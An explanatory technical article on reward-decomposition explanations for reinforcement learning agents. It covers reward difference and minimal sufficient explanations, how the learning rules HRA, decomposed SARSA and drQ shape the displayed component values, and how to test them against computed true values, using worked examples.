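# Are per-component reward explanations of AI decisions faithful, and do people understand them?

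## What a per-component reward explanation shows

A per-component reward explanation is a way of showing why an AI agent chose one action over another. It applies to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Designers usually build that reward from several components, such as a penalty for crashing, a bonus for arriving and a small penalty for using fuel. For each action, the explanation shows how much future reward the agent expects from each component, most often as a bar chart.

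Such charts raise the questions of whether the amounts shown reflect what drives the agent and whether readers draw correct conclusions from them. These questions can have different answers, since a reader can misunderstand an accurate chart or correctly interpret an inaccurate one.

### Rewards, values and choices

The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as a car's position and speed on a track. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time, without marking any single action as right or wrong.

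A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favors reaching the reward in fewer steps.

In the terms of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), reward measures performance at the moment and value measures it in the long run. The value that matters for explaining a choice belongs to an action $a$ in a state $s$:

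$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\right]$$

The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the total discounted reward the agent gets by taking $a$ and then following the policy $\pi$, averaged over random outcomes.

An agent that has learned these values can choose by taking the available action with the highest $Q$. This is the greedy policy, and a trained agent usually follows it in use. During training, the agent also occasionally takes a random action to find out where it leads, and this exploring policy has different values. For example, a step forward along the edge of a cliff is worth less to an agent that sometimes moves sideways at random, because it might fall. In problems too large for a table, a neural network typically estimates $Q$, so "the agent expects" is shorthand for "the network outputs".

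$Q$ is a poor explanation because it shows which action has the highest value but not why. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, a 2019 workshop paper by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, gives the example of a racing game in which the agent's car swerves. The car may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and $Q$ shows only that swerving had the highest value. A year earlier, Erwig, Fern and colleagues described the same problem in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. Their agent has 100 steps to collect fruit in a small grid, and lightning may kill it at any step. In one state, the four $Q$-values showed that the agent should move right, but not whether the reason was fruit (and which fruit) or safety from lightning.

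### Splitting the reward into components

The remedy relies on something designers already know. To write a reward function at all, they have to think about the separate circumstances that earn or cost reward, and they then add the pieces together. A reward component is one such piece, $R_c$, and the components add up to the total:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c}R_c(s,a)$$

Each component has a value of its own. The component value $Q_c(s,a)$ is the discounted future reward of type $c$ alone that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the split carries over from rewards to values:

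$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_c R_c\right]=\sum_c\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t R_c\right]=\sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove the same result with a weight on each component. The derivation requires every $Q_c$ to refer to the same policy $\pi$. If the crash value is calculated for one future course of driving and the fuel value for another, their sum is not the value of anything the car could do.

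Reward bars are a bar chart of the component values for one or more actions. Here are invented numbers for the swerving car, with braking as the alternative.

| Reward component | Swerve | Brake | Swerve minus brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | −1 | −7 | +6 |
| Progress towards the goal | 14 | 9 | +5 |
| Overtaking bonus | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Fuel | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Tyre wear | −5 | −2 | −3 |
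| Total | 6 | 0 | +6 |

So the car swerved partly to avoid a crash and partly to make progress, even though swerving scored worse on fuel and tyres. An ordinary agent computes only the bottom row, which shows none of this.

Each bar shows a component value, which combines a reward's size, probability and timing into one number. In Lunar Lander, a standard test task in which the agent lands a rocket on a pad, a crash gives a reward of −100. A crash value of −50 could mean an even chance of crashing immediately or, with a discount factor of 0.99, a certain crash 69 steps from now. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that explains agents through a language model, therefore splits $Q$ across time as well as by component.

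The bars also can't show which components the reward should have. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) points out that there are infinitely many ways to divide a reward function. Erwig's group gave the fruit grid nine components, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. If they had combined all the fruit into one component, the chart would have had two bars, and nobody could have told from it which fruit the agent was heading for. The agent's total values, and so its choices, could have been the same either way.

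### Reward differences and minimal sufficient explanations

People who ask why the car swerved generally mean: why did it swerve instead of braking? The right-hand column of the table answers that. It is a reward difference explanation (RDX), the component values of one action minus those of another:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is an advantage of $a_1$ and a negative difference is a disadvantage. The differences add up to the gap between the two totals. Any reward the two actions share cancels out. For example, progress is by far the tallest bar for swerving, at 14, but braking would have earned 9 of those points too, so the difference is 5.

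An RDX with five components is easy to take in, but some rewards have more. Juozapaitis and colleagues cite the video game Dota 2, whose reward sums more than ten components, including net worth, kills and deaths. For such cases they define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which gives the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages of the chosen action. It also gives the disadvantages that make each of those advantages necessary.

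The total disadvantage is $d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$, which for the car is 4 + 3 = 7. The positive half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of components whose differences sum to more than $d$. Adding advantages from the largest down until the sum exceeds $d$ gives this set. The 6 for crash avoidance is less than 7, but 6 + 5 = 11 is more, so MSX⁺ contains the components with advantages 6 and 5.

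Next comes the reason why nothing smaller would do. The just-insufficient advantage $v$ is the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member:

$$v=\sum_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^+}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^+}\Delta_c$$

Here $v$ = 11 − 5 = 6. The negative half, MSX⁻, is the smallest set of disadvantages whose magnitudes sum to more than $v$. Fuel alone is only 4, but fuel and tyre wear together come to 7, so MSX⁻ is {4, 3}. Someone who looks at the MSX sees that crash avoidance and progress together outweigh all the disadvantages combined, and that the disadvantages shown would outweigh crash avoidance alone.

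Because the MSX leaves out the overtaking bonus, it shows a lead of 4 (11 against 7) when the true lead is 6. In other examples it would also leave out small disadvantages, if a few large ones were enough to exceed $v$. It compares only two actions, so it doesn't explain why the car did not hold its line. When the chosen action is better or equal in every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both halves of the MSX empty, even though these are the clearest preferences.

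Progress is "necessary" only in the sense that crash avoidance alone is not enough to beat 7. The set {6, 2} sums to 8, which also beats 7, and it is as small as {6, 5}. The definition breaks the tie in favour of the larger sum. If the progress component is removed from the table, swerving still wins by 1, so it would be wrong to take the MSX to mean "the car would have braked had it not cared about progress".

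How the designer divides the reward matters even more here than it does for the bars. Suppose collisions with cars and collisions with barriers were logged separately, at +3 each. The largest advantage would then be the 5 for progress, and since 5 + 3 = 8 exceeds 7, MSX⁺ would become {5, 3}. Progress would now come first and the explanation would leave out half of the crash advantage, even though the car's total values had not changed.

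Evidence on how much the MSX shortens explanations comes mainly from the fruit grid. When Erwig and colleagues compared right with up, the three largest advantages, totaling 0.22, outweighed the four negative differences, which summed to −0.20. When they compared right with left, a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighed losses of about 0.12. Across all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, one component was sufficient in the vast majority of cases. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one synthetic grid in which almost every component is a fruit at a fixed spot, and a nearby fruit can easily outweigh the rest. Their MSX had only the positive half, and the 2019 paper added the negative half.

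Khan, Poupart and Black proposed a minimal sufficient explanation under nearly the same name in 2009. It required a perfect model of the environment and had to prove that the chosen action was better than every alternative at once. Erwig and colleagues object that such proofs get long, because the action may be better than each alternative for a different reason.

### From faster learning to explanation

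Reward decomposition was invented to simplify agents, not to explain their decisions. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a complex agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Every subagent passed its $Q$-values to an arbitrator, which took the action with the highest sum. A subagent that deals with one kind of reward can be simpler because it can sometimes ignore most of the state.

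Van Seijen and colleagues applied the idea to deep learning to speed up learning. In one of their tasks, an agent collects five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations on a grid. They gave each location its own reward function and its own output from a shared network, and the agent did clearly better than a standard one with the same network. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, their method scored above human level. The component values help the agent learn, and the trained agent still adds them up each time it selects an action.

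That feature makes them attractive as explanations. Erwig and colleagues noticed that Russell and Zimdars's formulation fits a single agent if "subagent" is replaced with "reward type", and used it to produce the first RDXs. Juozapaitis and colleagues then objected that several of the older learning rules yield component values that are inconsistent with each other, and adapted a rule that fixes this.

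Decomposition has since become the usual way to explain an agent's action by the reward it seeks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists ten works that give this kind of explanation, and eight of them use decomposition. Of the 238 explainability papers in the same survey, only 55 ran a user study. Splitting the reward no longer takes much labour. TalkToAgent gives the reward function's code to a language model, which identifies the meaningful components and rewrites the function to return them separately.

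### Faithful to the computation, accurate about outcomes

Researchers commonly call an explanation faithful when it is close to the agent's true policy or behaviour, as *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. That definition is too loose for reward bars, because a component value is both an input to a decision and a forecast.

Reward bars are faithful to the computation if they display the values the agent used to choose its action. They are accurate about outcomes if the displayed values match the rewards of each type that follow when the agent acts as it does. If an agent adds up its component values and takes the action with the highest total, a chart of those values is automatically faithful to the computation. The chart may still be inaccurate about outcomes, because the values are a network's estimates and may be wrong even after training. MacGlashan and colleagues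 warn that they represent "an agent's beliefs, not ground truth".

The $Q$-estimates might also be accurate forecasts without determining the agent's choice. Many agents choose actions with a separate policy network instead of looking up the highest $Q$. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the link between component values and decisions is weaker when training adjusts that network directly from the rewards the agent collected, rather than through the $Q$-estimates.

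*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) describes a model that splits the value of a player's action into expected tactical features and the weights on them. The model learns these values from recorded play, and they estimate what tends to follow an action when players behave as they did in the data. The estimates may well be accurate, but no footballer computed them before passing the ball, so there is no computation for them to be faithful to.

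*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes as three separate things to explain. In its example, an agent finds its way by signs that give directions and distances. The agent uses only the directions, but an onlooker could use the distances to predict how well it will do.

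The sense that matters depends on who is using the explanation. An engineer debugging an agent wants to know what entered the calculation, including any errors, while a passenger who sees a small bar for crashes wants to know whether the car will crash.

### Sound and unsound readings

People can misread even a chart that is faithful in the relevant sense. There are four cases, since a chart may or may not be faithful and a reader may or may not interpret it correctly. Published work on these agents provides material for all four.

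Lunar Lander is an example of skilled readers using a faithful chart. Designers often add shaping rewards, small extra rewards that steer an agent towards its goal during training. In this task, they include rewards for low speed and for closeness to the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined a trained lander just above the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. The MSX for firing the main engine consisted largely of the speed and distance rewards. The researchers concluded that the shaping rewards dominated the agent's decisions, which looks right because the agent did choose by those values. MacGlashan and colleagues later used a different measure and found the same heavy reliance on shaping rewards in a different kind of lander.

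The same kind of chart can mislead readers when a component is large for every action. MacGlashan and colleagues give the example of a component that contributes a lot of value but almost the same amount whatever the agent does, so removing it would hardly change the choice. If a bonus of 30 for staying in the race were added to both columns of the car's table, it would be the tallest bar in the chart but would have no effect on the decision to swerve. Someone who reads height as importance would wrongly name the bonus as the main reason, even though the chart's values are correct.

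A chart of component values can be faithful to an agent's computation but inaccurate about outcomes. In a small grid with cliffs, gold bars and a treasure, Juozapaitis and colleagues observed an agent that stopped directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. Its component values predicted about the same treasure reward whichever way it moved, plus some gold for any move that did not end the game. A reader who concludes that the agent passed up the treasure because it expected gold has understood the decision correctly. But the agent never collected the gold. The learning rule had trained each component as though the agent would pursue that component alone, so the gold value was based on a route the agent would not take. Anyone who read the chart correctly and used it to predict the agent's earnings would have been misled.

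In the remaining case, both go wrong. For the lander that learned under the same rule, Juozapaitis and colleagues found very large positive values for components that can only subtract points, including the penalty for speed. Small errors early in training had fed back into the network's own targets and grown. The agent did add these values into its totals, but no such reward exists, and a person who saw a tall positive bar labelled "velocity" would naturally conclude that the lander earns points for going fast. The researchers avoided this mistake because they knew the sign of every component in the reward function, which a person looking only at the bars does not know.

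## What the learning rules guarantee about the displayed values

Component values add up to the total value only if they all describe the same policy. During training there is no settled policy, because the agent's behaviour changes as its values change. The learning program therefore has to assume a next action for the agent, and that choice determines which policy the finished bars describe. If two programs make this choice differently, their agents can learn from the same experience and end up with different charts.

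In the simplest setting, the program keeps a table with one entry for each state, action and component. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r_c$ of each type and arrives in state $s'$. The program then updates each entry:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the target in square brackets. The target is the reward just received plus a discounted table entry that stands for the rewards still to come. The table has an entry for every action available in $s'$, so the program must pick one of those actions as the next action, $a'$. Juozapaitis and colleagues write three learning methods as a single algorithm in which only the choice of $a'$ differs.

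### Three choices of next action

The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) is the method that van Seijen and colleagues built to speed up learning. For each component it uses the action that is best for that component alone:

$$a'_c=\arg\max_{a}Q_c(s',a)$$

This amounts to running ordinary Q-learning, the standard method for learning the best policy's values, on each component separately. A single update may use "brake" as the next action for the crash component and "accelerate" for the progress component.

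Russell and Zimdars introduced decomposed SARSA, which updates every component's value using the same next action. That action is the one the agent actually takes, even if it is a random exploratory one. Erwig and colleagues trained their fruit-collecting agent this way, so the first published reward difference explanations describe an agent that still sometimes moves at random.

Decomposed Q-learning, or drQ, also uses one action for all components, but it picks the action with the best total:

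$$a'=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a)$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues took this rule from Kok and Vlassis's 2004 algorithm for teams of agents and replaced "agent" with "reward type". Other researchers use the same rule under other names. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), for instance, compares the training targets of HRA and a method called RD². The targets differ only in whether each component has its own next action or all components share the action with the highest summed value.

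### Treasure, gold or waiting

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can take treasure for a reward of 15, take gold for a reward of 10, or wait, which gives no reward and leaves it in the same state. Taking treasure or gold ends the game. Treasure and gold are separate reward components. The best policy is to take the treasure immediately.

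All three rules learn the same values for the two actions that end the game, since no action follows them, but they learn different values for waiting.

Under HRA, the best next action for the treasure component is to take the treasure, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 in treasure. The best next action for the gold component is to take the gold, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in gold. The total is 22.5, which is more than the 15 for taking the treasure, so the agent waits. One step later it is in the same state with the same values, so it waits forever and earns nothing.

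Under drQ, the best action after waiting, judged by total value, is to take the treasure, so waiting is worth 13.5 in treasure and 0 in gold. The agent takes the treasure immediately because doing so is worth 15.

For decomposed SARSA, suppose that 30% of actions during training are random, spread evenly over the three options. The agent then takes the treasure 80% of the time, takes the gold 10% of the time and waits 10% of the time. If $G$ is the gold that this exploring agent can expect from the state, then

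$$G=0.1\times10+0.1\times0.9\,G,\qquad\text{so}\qquad G=\frac{1}{0.91}\approx1.10$$

Waiting delays this by one step, which makes the gold bar 0.9 × 1.10 ≈ 0.99. The same calculation makes the treasure bar about 11.87, so the total for waiting is 12.86. The agent therefore takes the treasure and never the gold when it is used with exploration switched off.

| | HRA | Decomposed SARSA | drQ |
|---|---|---|---|
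| Take treasure (treasure, gold) | 15, 0 | 15, 0 | 15, 0 |
| Take gold (treasure, gold) | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Wait (treasure, gold) | 13.5, 9 | 11.87, 0.99 | 13.5, 0 |
| Total for waiting | 22.5 | 12.86 | 13.5 |
| What the greedy agent does | Waits forever | Takes treasure | Takes treasure |
| What it really earns after waiting once | 0, 0 | 13.5, 0 | 13.5, 0 |

All three sets of bars are faithful to the computation, since each agent chooses by the values shown. Only the drQ bars are also accurate about outcomes under the greedy policy. The SARSA bars are accurate for the exploring policy, so they would be right if the agent kept acting at random 30% of the time in use. No single policy matches both HRA bars for waiting, because the treasure bar is right for an agent that maximizes only treasure and the gold bar for one that maximizes only gold. HRA and drQ show the same treasure bar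 for waiting, 13.5, but it is correct only for drQ because the two agents behave differently afterward.

The SARSA error changes the explanation, even though it looks small. Under drQ, the RDX for taking the treasure instead of waiting is +1.5 in treasure and 0 in gold. Neither component favors waiting, so both halves of the MSX are empty. Under decomposed SARSA, the RDX is +3.13 in treasure and −0.99 in gold, so the MSX lists gold as a disadvantage that the treasure had to outweigh. A reader would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent gave up some chance of gold. Even if it had waited, it would then have taken the treasure.

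Less exploration shrinks the false bar, to 0.31 with 10% random actions and to 0.03 with 1%. But at 1% the agent tries the gold only about once in 300 decisions, and an explanation that compares actions needs good values for actions the agent normally avoids. Juozapaitis and colleagues reject this remedy for that reason. Lowering exploration to zero slowly enough would solve the problem in theory, but they lowered their rate to 10% and held it there. The problem also matters for the evidence on human understanding, because researchers used a SARSA-trained agent in a laboratory experiment and HRA agents in several online studies.

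### Why HRA overestimates

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace HRA's fault to the order of two operations. The agent can take only one next action, so the value of the next state should be the maximum of a sum. HRA computes a sum of maxima, which is never smaller:

$$\sum_{c}\max_{a}Q_c(s',a)\;\geq\;\max_{a}\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a)$$

The two sides are equal when one action is best for every component. They differ when components favour different actions, which is also when people are most likely to want an explanation.

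Laroche and colleagues call a state like the one in the example an attractor. With two prizes $r_1$ and $r_2$, the agent waits forever if $\gamma$ is greater than both $r_1/(r_1+r_2)$ and $r_2/(r_1+r_2)$. For prizes of 15 and 10, the threshold is 0.6. This can happen without a wait action, because walking into a wall also leaves the agent in place. In another of their examples, the agent has a wall on one side and a fruit in each of the other three directions, so moving towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, HRA's value is 2.43 for walking into the wall and 2.36 for moving towards any of the fruits, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

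Attractors also appeared in practice, in a simplified Pac-Man game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent trained with the HRA rule went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly.

An HRA agent can also choose the right action while its chart shows the wrong values. If the discount factor in the treasure example is 0.5, HRA's value for waiting is 7.5 + 5 = 12.5, and the agent correctly takes the treasure. But its chart shows 5 points of gold for waiting, when the correct amount is 0. Juozapaitis and colleagues make the general point that even when an HRA agent performs well, its component values do not describe what it will do.

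Penalties have the same fault. Each penalty component assumes the agent will next take the actions that best avoid that one penalty, so any penalty that good flying could still prevent looks avoidable, even if the agent will not fly that way. Juozapaitis and colleagues' HRA lander chose to do nothing shortly before a crash instead of firing its main engine. The RDX showed that the agent preferred doing nothing because this avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. A crash ends those penalties early, and the researchers attribute the agent's preference for crashing to optimising each component separately.

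Van Seijen and colleagues also tried a version without the ordering fault. It averages over all next actions, as though the agent would act completely at random from then on, so the component values refer to one policy and add up correctly. This version did better on their fruit task than the one with separate maxima. But its bars would describe an agent that acts at random. In the treasure example, they would show 4.29 points of gold for waiting, more than four times as much as the SARSA bars.

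### The convergence theorem for drQ

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ learns the right component values. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy and $Q_c^t$ the table for component $c$ after $t$ updates. Under the standard conditions for Q-learning, with probability one,

$$Q_c^{t}(s,a)\;\to\;Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a)\quad\text{for every component } c\text{, state } s\text{ and action } a$$

The theorem applies to tables, in which every state and action has its own entry. The program has to update every entry infinitely often, and the learning rates must satisfy

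$$\sum_t\alpha_t=\infty,\qquad\sum_t\alpha_t^2<\infty$$

The first sum makes the steps large enough in total to correct any starting value, and the second makes them shrink fast enough for random fluctuations to average out. A learning rate of $1/n$ at the $n$-th update of an entry satisfies both. The agent can explore any amount during learning, because the next action used in drQ's update does not depend on the one the agent actually takes. The practical advantage over decomposed SARSA is that the agent can try bad actions often enough to learn their values without its own random choices affecting the bars.

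The convergence result for the total is old. In the first version of their paper, Laroche and colleagues showed that the component updates add up to exactly the ordinary Q-learning update, so the usual convergence proof applies. That proof relies on contraction, which means that if two tables differ by at most some amount, one round of updates leaves them differing by at most $\gamma$ times that amount. Repeated updates therefore move all tables towards the same limit.

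The components lack this property, as the treasure example shows. Suppose that early in training, taking the treasure has a value of 9.9 in one table and 10.1 in another, while taking the gold has a value of 10 in both. In the first table, gold has the best total, so the targets for waiting are 0 in treasure and 9 in gold. In the second, treasure has the best total, so the targets are 9.09 in treasure and 0 in gold. A difference of 0.2 between the tables therefore produces a difference of about 9 in each component, although the total targets, 9 and 9.09, differ by only 0.09.

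Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this problem by showing that the update becomes a contraction after a finite number of steps. In the example, the final totals are 15 for the treasure and 13.5 for waiting, a gap of 1.5. Because the totals converge, they all eventually stay within 0.75 of their final values. From then on the treasure always has the best total, so the next action no longer changes. Each component's update then evaluates a fixed policy, and that kind of update is a contraction.

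The argument holds only if one action is strictly better than the rest. If the gold were also worth 15, both prizes would be optimal, and the value of waiting could be 13.5 in treasure, 13.5 in gold or any mixture of the two that adds up to 13.5. There would be no single correct chart to converge to. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses a related problem in agents that pursue several objectives and break ties at random. It suggests always choosing the first tied action in the list. That works in a deterministic environment, but where outcomes are random, noise in the estimates would keep changing which action appears slightly better.

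Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, seem to contradict the theorem. They prove convergence for a broad class of algorithms that choose the next action as drQ does, but only for the total. They write that the value of a single component does not represent "any specific semantics such as expected return" and becomes meaningful only in the sum, because the next action comes from the total and no component solves an optimality equation of its own. They are right about the equation, so a drQ treasure bar doesn't show the most treasure the agent could get. But once the best action in each state has settled, the bar does show the treasure the agent will get while pursuing the total, which is what an explanation should show. Their claim is therefore correct when training is unfinished or actions tie for best, but too strong otherwise.

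### What neural networks take away

Few interesting problems fit in a table, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also describe a neural version of drQ, in which each component has its own network output and the next action comes from an older copy of the network. They offer no proof for this version. A network shares its weights across states, so an update that improves one value may make another worse, whereas changing one table entry leaves the others as they were. The agent also cannot visit every state infinitely often when there are far more states than it will ever see.

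The bars remain faithful to the computation, but they are no longer guaranteed to be accurate about outcomes. Good performance doesn't guarantee this either, because errors in different components can cancel. If the network overstates every treasure value by 3 and understates every gold value by 3, the agent still acts perfectly because all the totals are right, even though every bar is wrong.

Learned values do sometimes have the wrong sign. MacGlashan and colleagues observed that after a lander had learned to land, its crash values drifted above and below zero, although a crash can only reduce the score. Adding a constraint that kept these values negative made the bars easier to interpret but did not change how well the lander flew, so the error had not been visible in its behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues trace the much larger wrong-signed values in their HRA lander to Adam, a common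 optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

Predicting many values with one network is also harder than predicting one. A change that improves the prediction for one component may worsen it for another, and components with large rewards can dominate training. MacGlashan and colleagues found that a simple decomposition of soft actor-critic, a standard method, performed significantly worse than the original. Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation. One fault, which resembled HRA's, was that the decomposed version took the lower estimate separately for each component, which mixed the two networks and made the total too low. MacGlashan and colleagues instead take all the components from whichever network has the lower total. With this change and a training procedure that reduces conflicts between components, the decomposed version matched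 the original's performance and sometimes exceeded it.

The difference between exploring and greedy behaviour also matters for soft actor-critic, which rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. MacGlashan and colleagues treat this bonus as one more component. The bars therefore describe a deliberately random policy. If the deployed agent always takes its most likely action, they are slightly inaccurate for the same reason as the SARSA bars.

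Another drawback of drQ is that it complicates the shortcut of letting each component ignore most of the state, for instance everything except the agent and one fruit. The shortcut causes no difficulty under HRA, because the component's next action depends on that fruit alone. Under drQ the next action depends on everything in the game, so a component that receives information about only one fruit cannot determine it. Laroche and colleagues prove that their version of drQ reaches the optimal policy if every component receives the full state, but offer no guarantee otherwise. In their experiments the method always converged anyway.

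### Moving reward between components

Suppose none of these problems arises and every displayed value is exact. The bars still depend on how the designer labelled the rewards. Let the designer take an amount $f(s,a)$ out of the treasure component and put it into the gold component:

$$R'_{\text{treasure}}=R_{\text{treasure}}-f,\qquad R'_{\text{gold}}=R_{\text{gold}}+f$$

The total reward is the same, so a drQ agent behaves as before. But the treasure bar for action $a$ in state $s$ falls by $F(s,a)$, the discounted sum of $f$ that follows from taking $a$ in $s$, and the gold bar rises by the same amount.

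For example, the treasure might be a chest full of gold coins, and the designer might log 5 of its 15 points as gold. The second column of numbers below shows the result. The agent still takes the chest, but part of the chest's advantage over waiting is now in gold. If the designer logs 10 of the points as gold, the RDX between the chest and the gold becomes +5 in treasure and 0 in gold, so the chest no longer has a disadvantage and the MSX is empty.

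| (treasure, gold) | Original labels | 5 points of the chest logged as gold | Potential-based transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take treasure | 15, 0 | 10, 5 | 19, −4 |
| Take gold | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 4, 6 |
| Wait | 13.5, 0 | 9, 4.5 | 17.5, −4 |
| RDX, treasure minus gold | +15, −10 | +10, −5 | +15, −10 |
| RDX, treasure minus wait | +1.5, 0 | +1, +0.5 | +1.5, 0 |

Assigning a reward to a different component may change an HRA agent's behaviour as well as its bars. If the designer logs the gold's 10 points as treasure, the gold component is always zero, the value of waiting falls from 22.5 to 13.5, and the agent takes the treasure.

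The last column shows a special kind of transfer. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with a potential of zero once the game is over. The amount transferred at each step is

$$f=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Designers know this formula from reward shaping. Van Seijen and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that an extra reward of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The discounted sum explains why, because each term cancels part of the next:

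$$F(s_0,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)\right]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the starting potential is left, and it is the same for every action. The state has a potential of 4 in the table, so every treasure bar rises by 4 and every gold bar falls by 4. The raw chart now shows negative gold for waiting, even though no one can lose gold in this game. The shift cancels in the RDX, so the differences are the same as with the original labels.

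No other transfer has this property. For every RDX to stay the same, $F(s,a)$ must equal some number $g(s)$ that doesn't depend on the action. The transfer at each step is then, on average, $g(s)-\gamma\,g(s')$, which is the potential-based formula with $\Phi=-g$. Even moving one point per step from one component to the other changes the RDXs here, because the actions that end the game move 1 point in total and waiting moves 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

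A shaping reward that forms its own component, as in Lunar Lander, would therefore have equal bars for all actions if it were exactly potential-based. It would add nothing to any RDX and could never appear in an MSX. The shaping rewards that made up the lander's MSX therefore either were not potential-based at the agent's discount factor or had inaccurate learned values.

The cancellation also fails if the chart splits the values by time step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends reward decomposition this way to show when an agent following a given policy collects each type of reward. In the example, the potential-based transfer adds −4 to the gold value of taking the treasure, all at the first step. For waiting, it adds −0.4 at the first step and, after discounting, −3.6 at the second. The totals are equal but the amounts at each step differ,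 so a step-by-step chart of the differences between the two actions would show gold effects that come entirely from the labelling.

Some researchers have looked for a rule for choosing the best decomposition. According to *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Grimm and Singh consider a decomposition meaningful if the agent can obtain each reward without collecting the others. The original labels in the example pass, because an agent that wants only treasure never collects gold. The labels that log the chest partly as gold fail. The rule suits prizes better than penalties. A car cannot make progress without burning fuel, so separate progress and fuel components would also fail, though few drivers would want a chart that merged them.

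## Comparing the displayed values with computed true values

The convergence theorem for drQ applies to tables after unlimited training, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular neural network's bars are accurate. A tester can compute the rewards that actually follow each action and compare them with the bars. This shows how accurately the bars predict outcomes, but not whether they are faithful to the network's computation.

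### How to compute a true value

The tester first freezes the agent's policy $\pi$, so that it no longer changes with experience. In a small environment with known rules, the true component values then solve one equation for each state, action and component:

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=R_c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,Q_c^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))$$

Here $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. A computer can start with every value at zero and repeatedly recalculate the left side from the right. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the error falls below 1% of its original size within 459 passes. If $\hat Q_c$ is the learned value and $N$ the number of bars across all states, actions and components, the average absolute deviation is

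$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c,s,a}\left|\hat Q_c(s,a)-Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\right|$$

Large environments have too many states for this, so the tester estimates the true values with rollouts. In each rollout, the tester puts a simulator into state $s$, forces action $a$ and then lets the frozen agent act until the episode ends. The tester adds up the discounted rewards of each type and averages these totals over many rollouts. The averages are noisy. Suppose half the flights from some state end in a crash worth −100 and the other half end safely. Ignoring discounting, the true crash value is −50, but the estimate has a standard error of 5 after 100 rollouts and 0.5 after 10,000.

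The tester also has to freeze the way the agent breaks ties. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* includes a state in which two actions give rewards of (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), which both add up to 1. An agent that picks between them at random learns their average, (7, −3, −3), for the step before. If the tester's copy of the agent always takes the first action, the comparison shows an error of 2 in two components, even though the agent learned the correct values for its own random choices.

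Some systems, such as *TalkToAgent*, run a simulator forward and report each type of reward at each step, instead of using learned component values. These rewards are as accurate as the simulator, but they are not the values the agent used to choose its action. The method also follows only the most probable future. For example, if a crash has a reward of −100 and a 10% chance of happening, its true value is −10, but the most probable run shows 0.

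### Cliffworld

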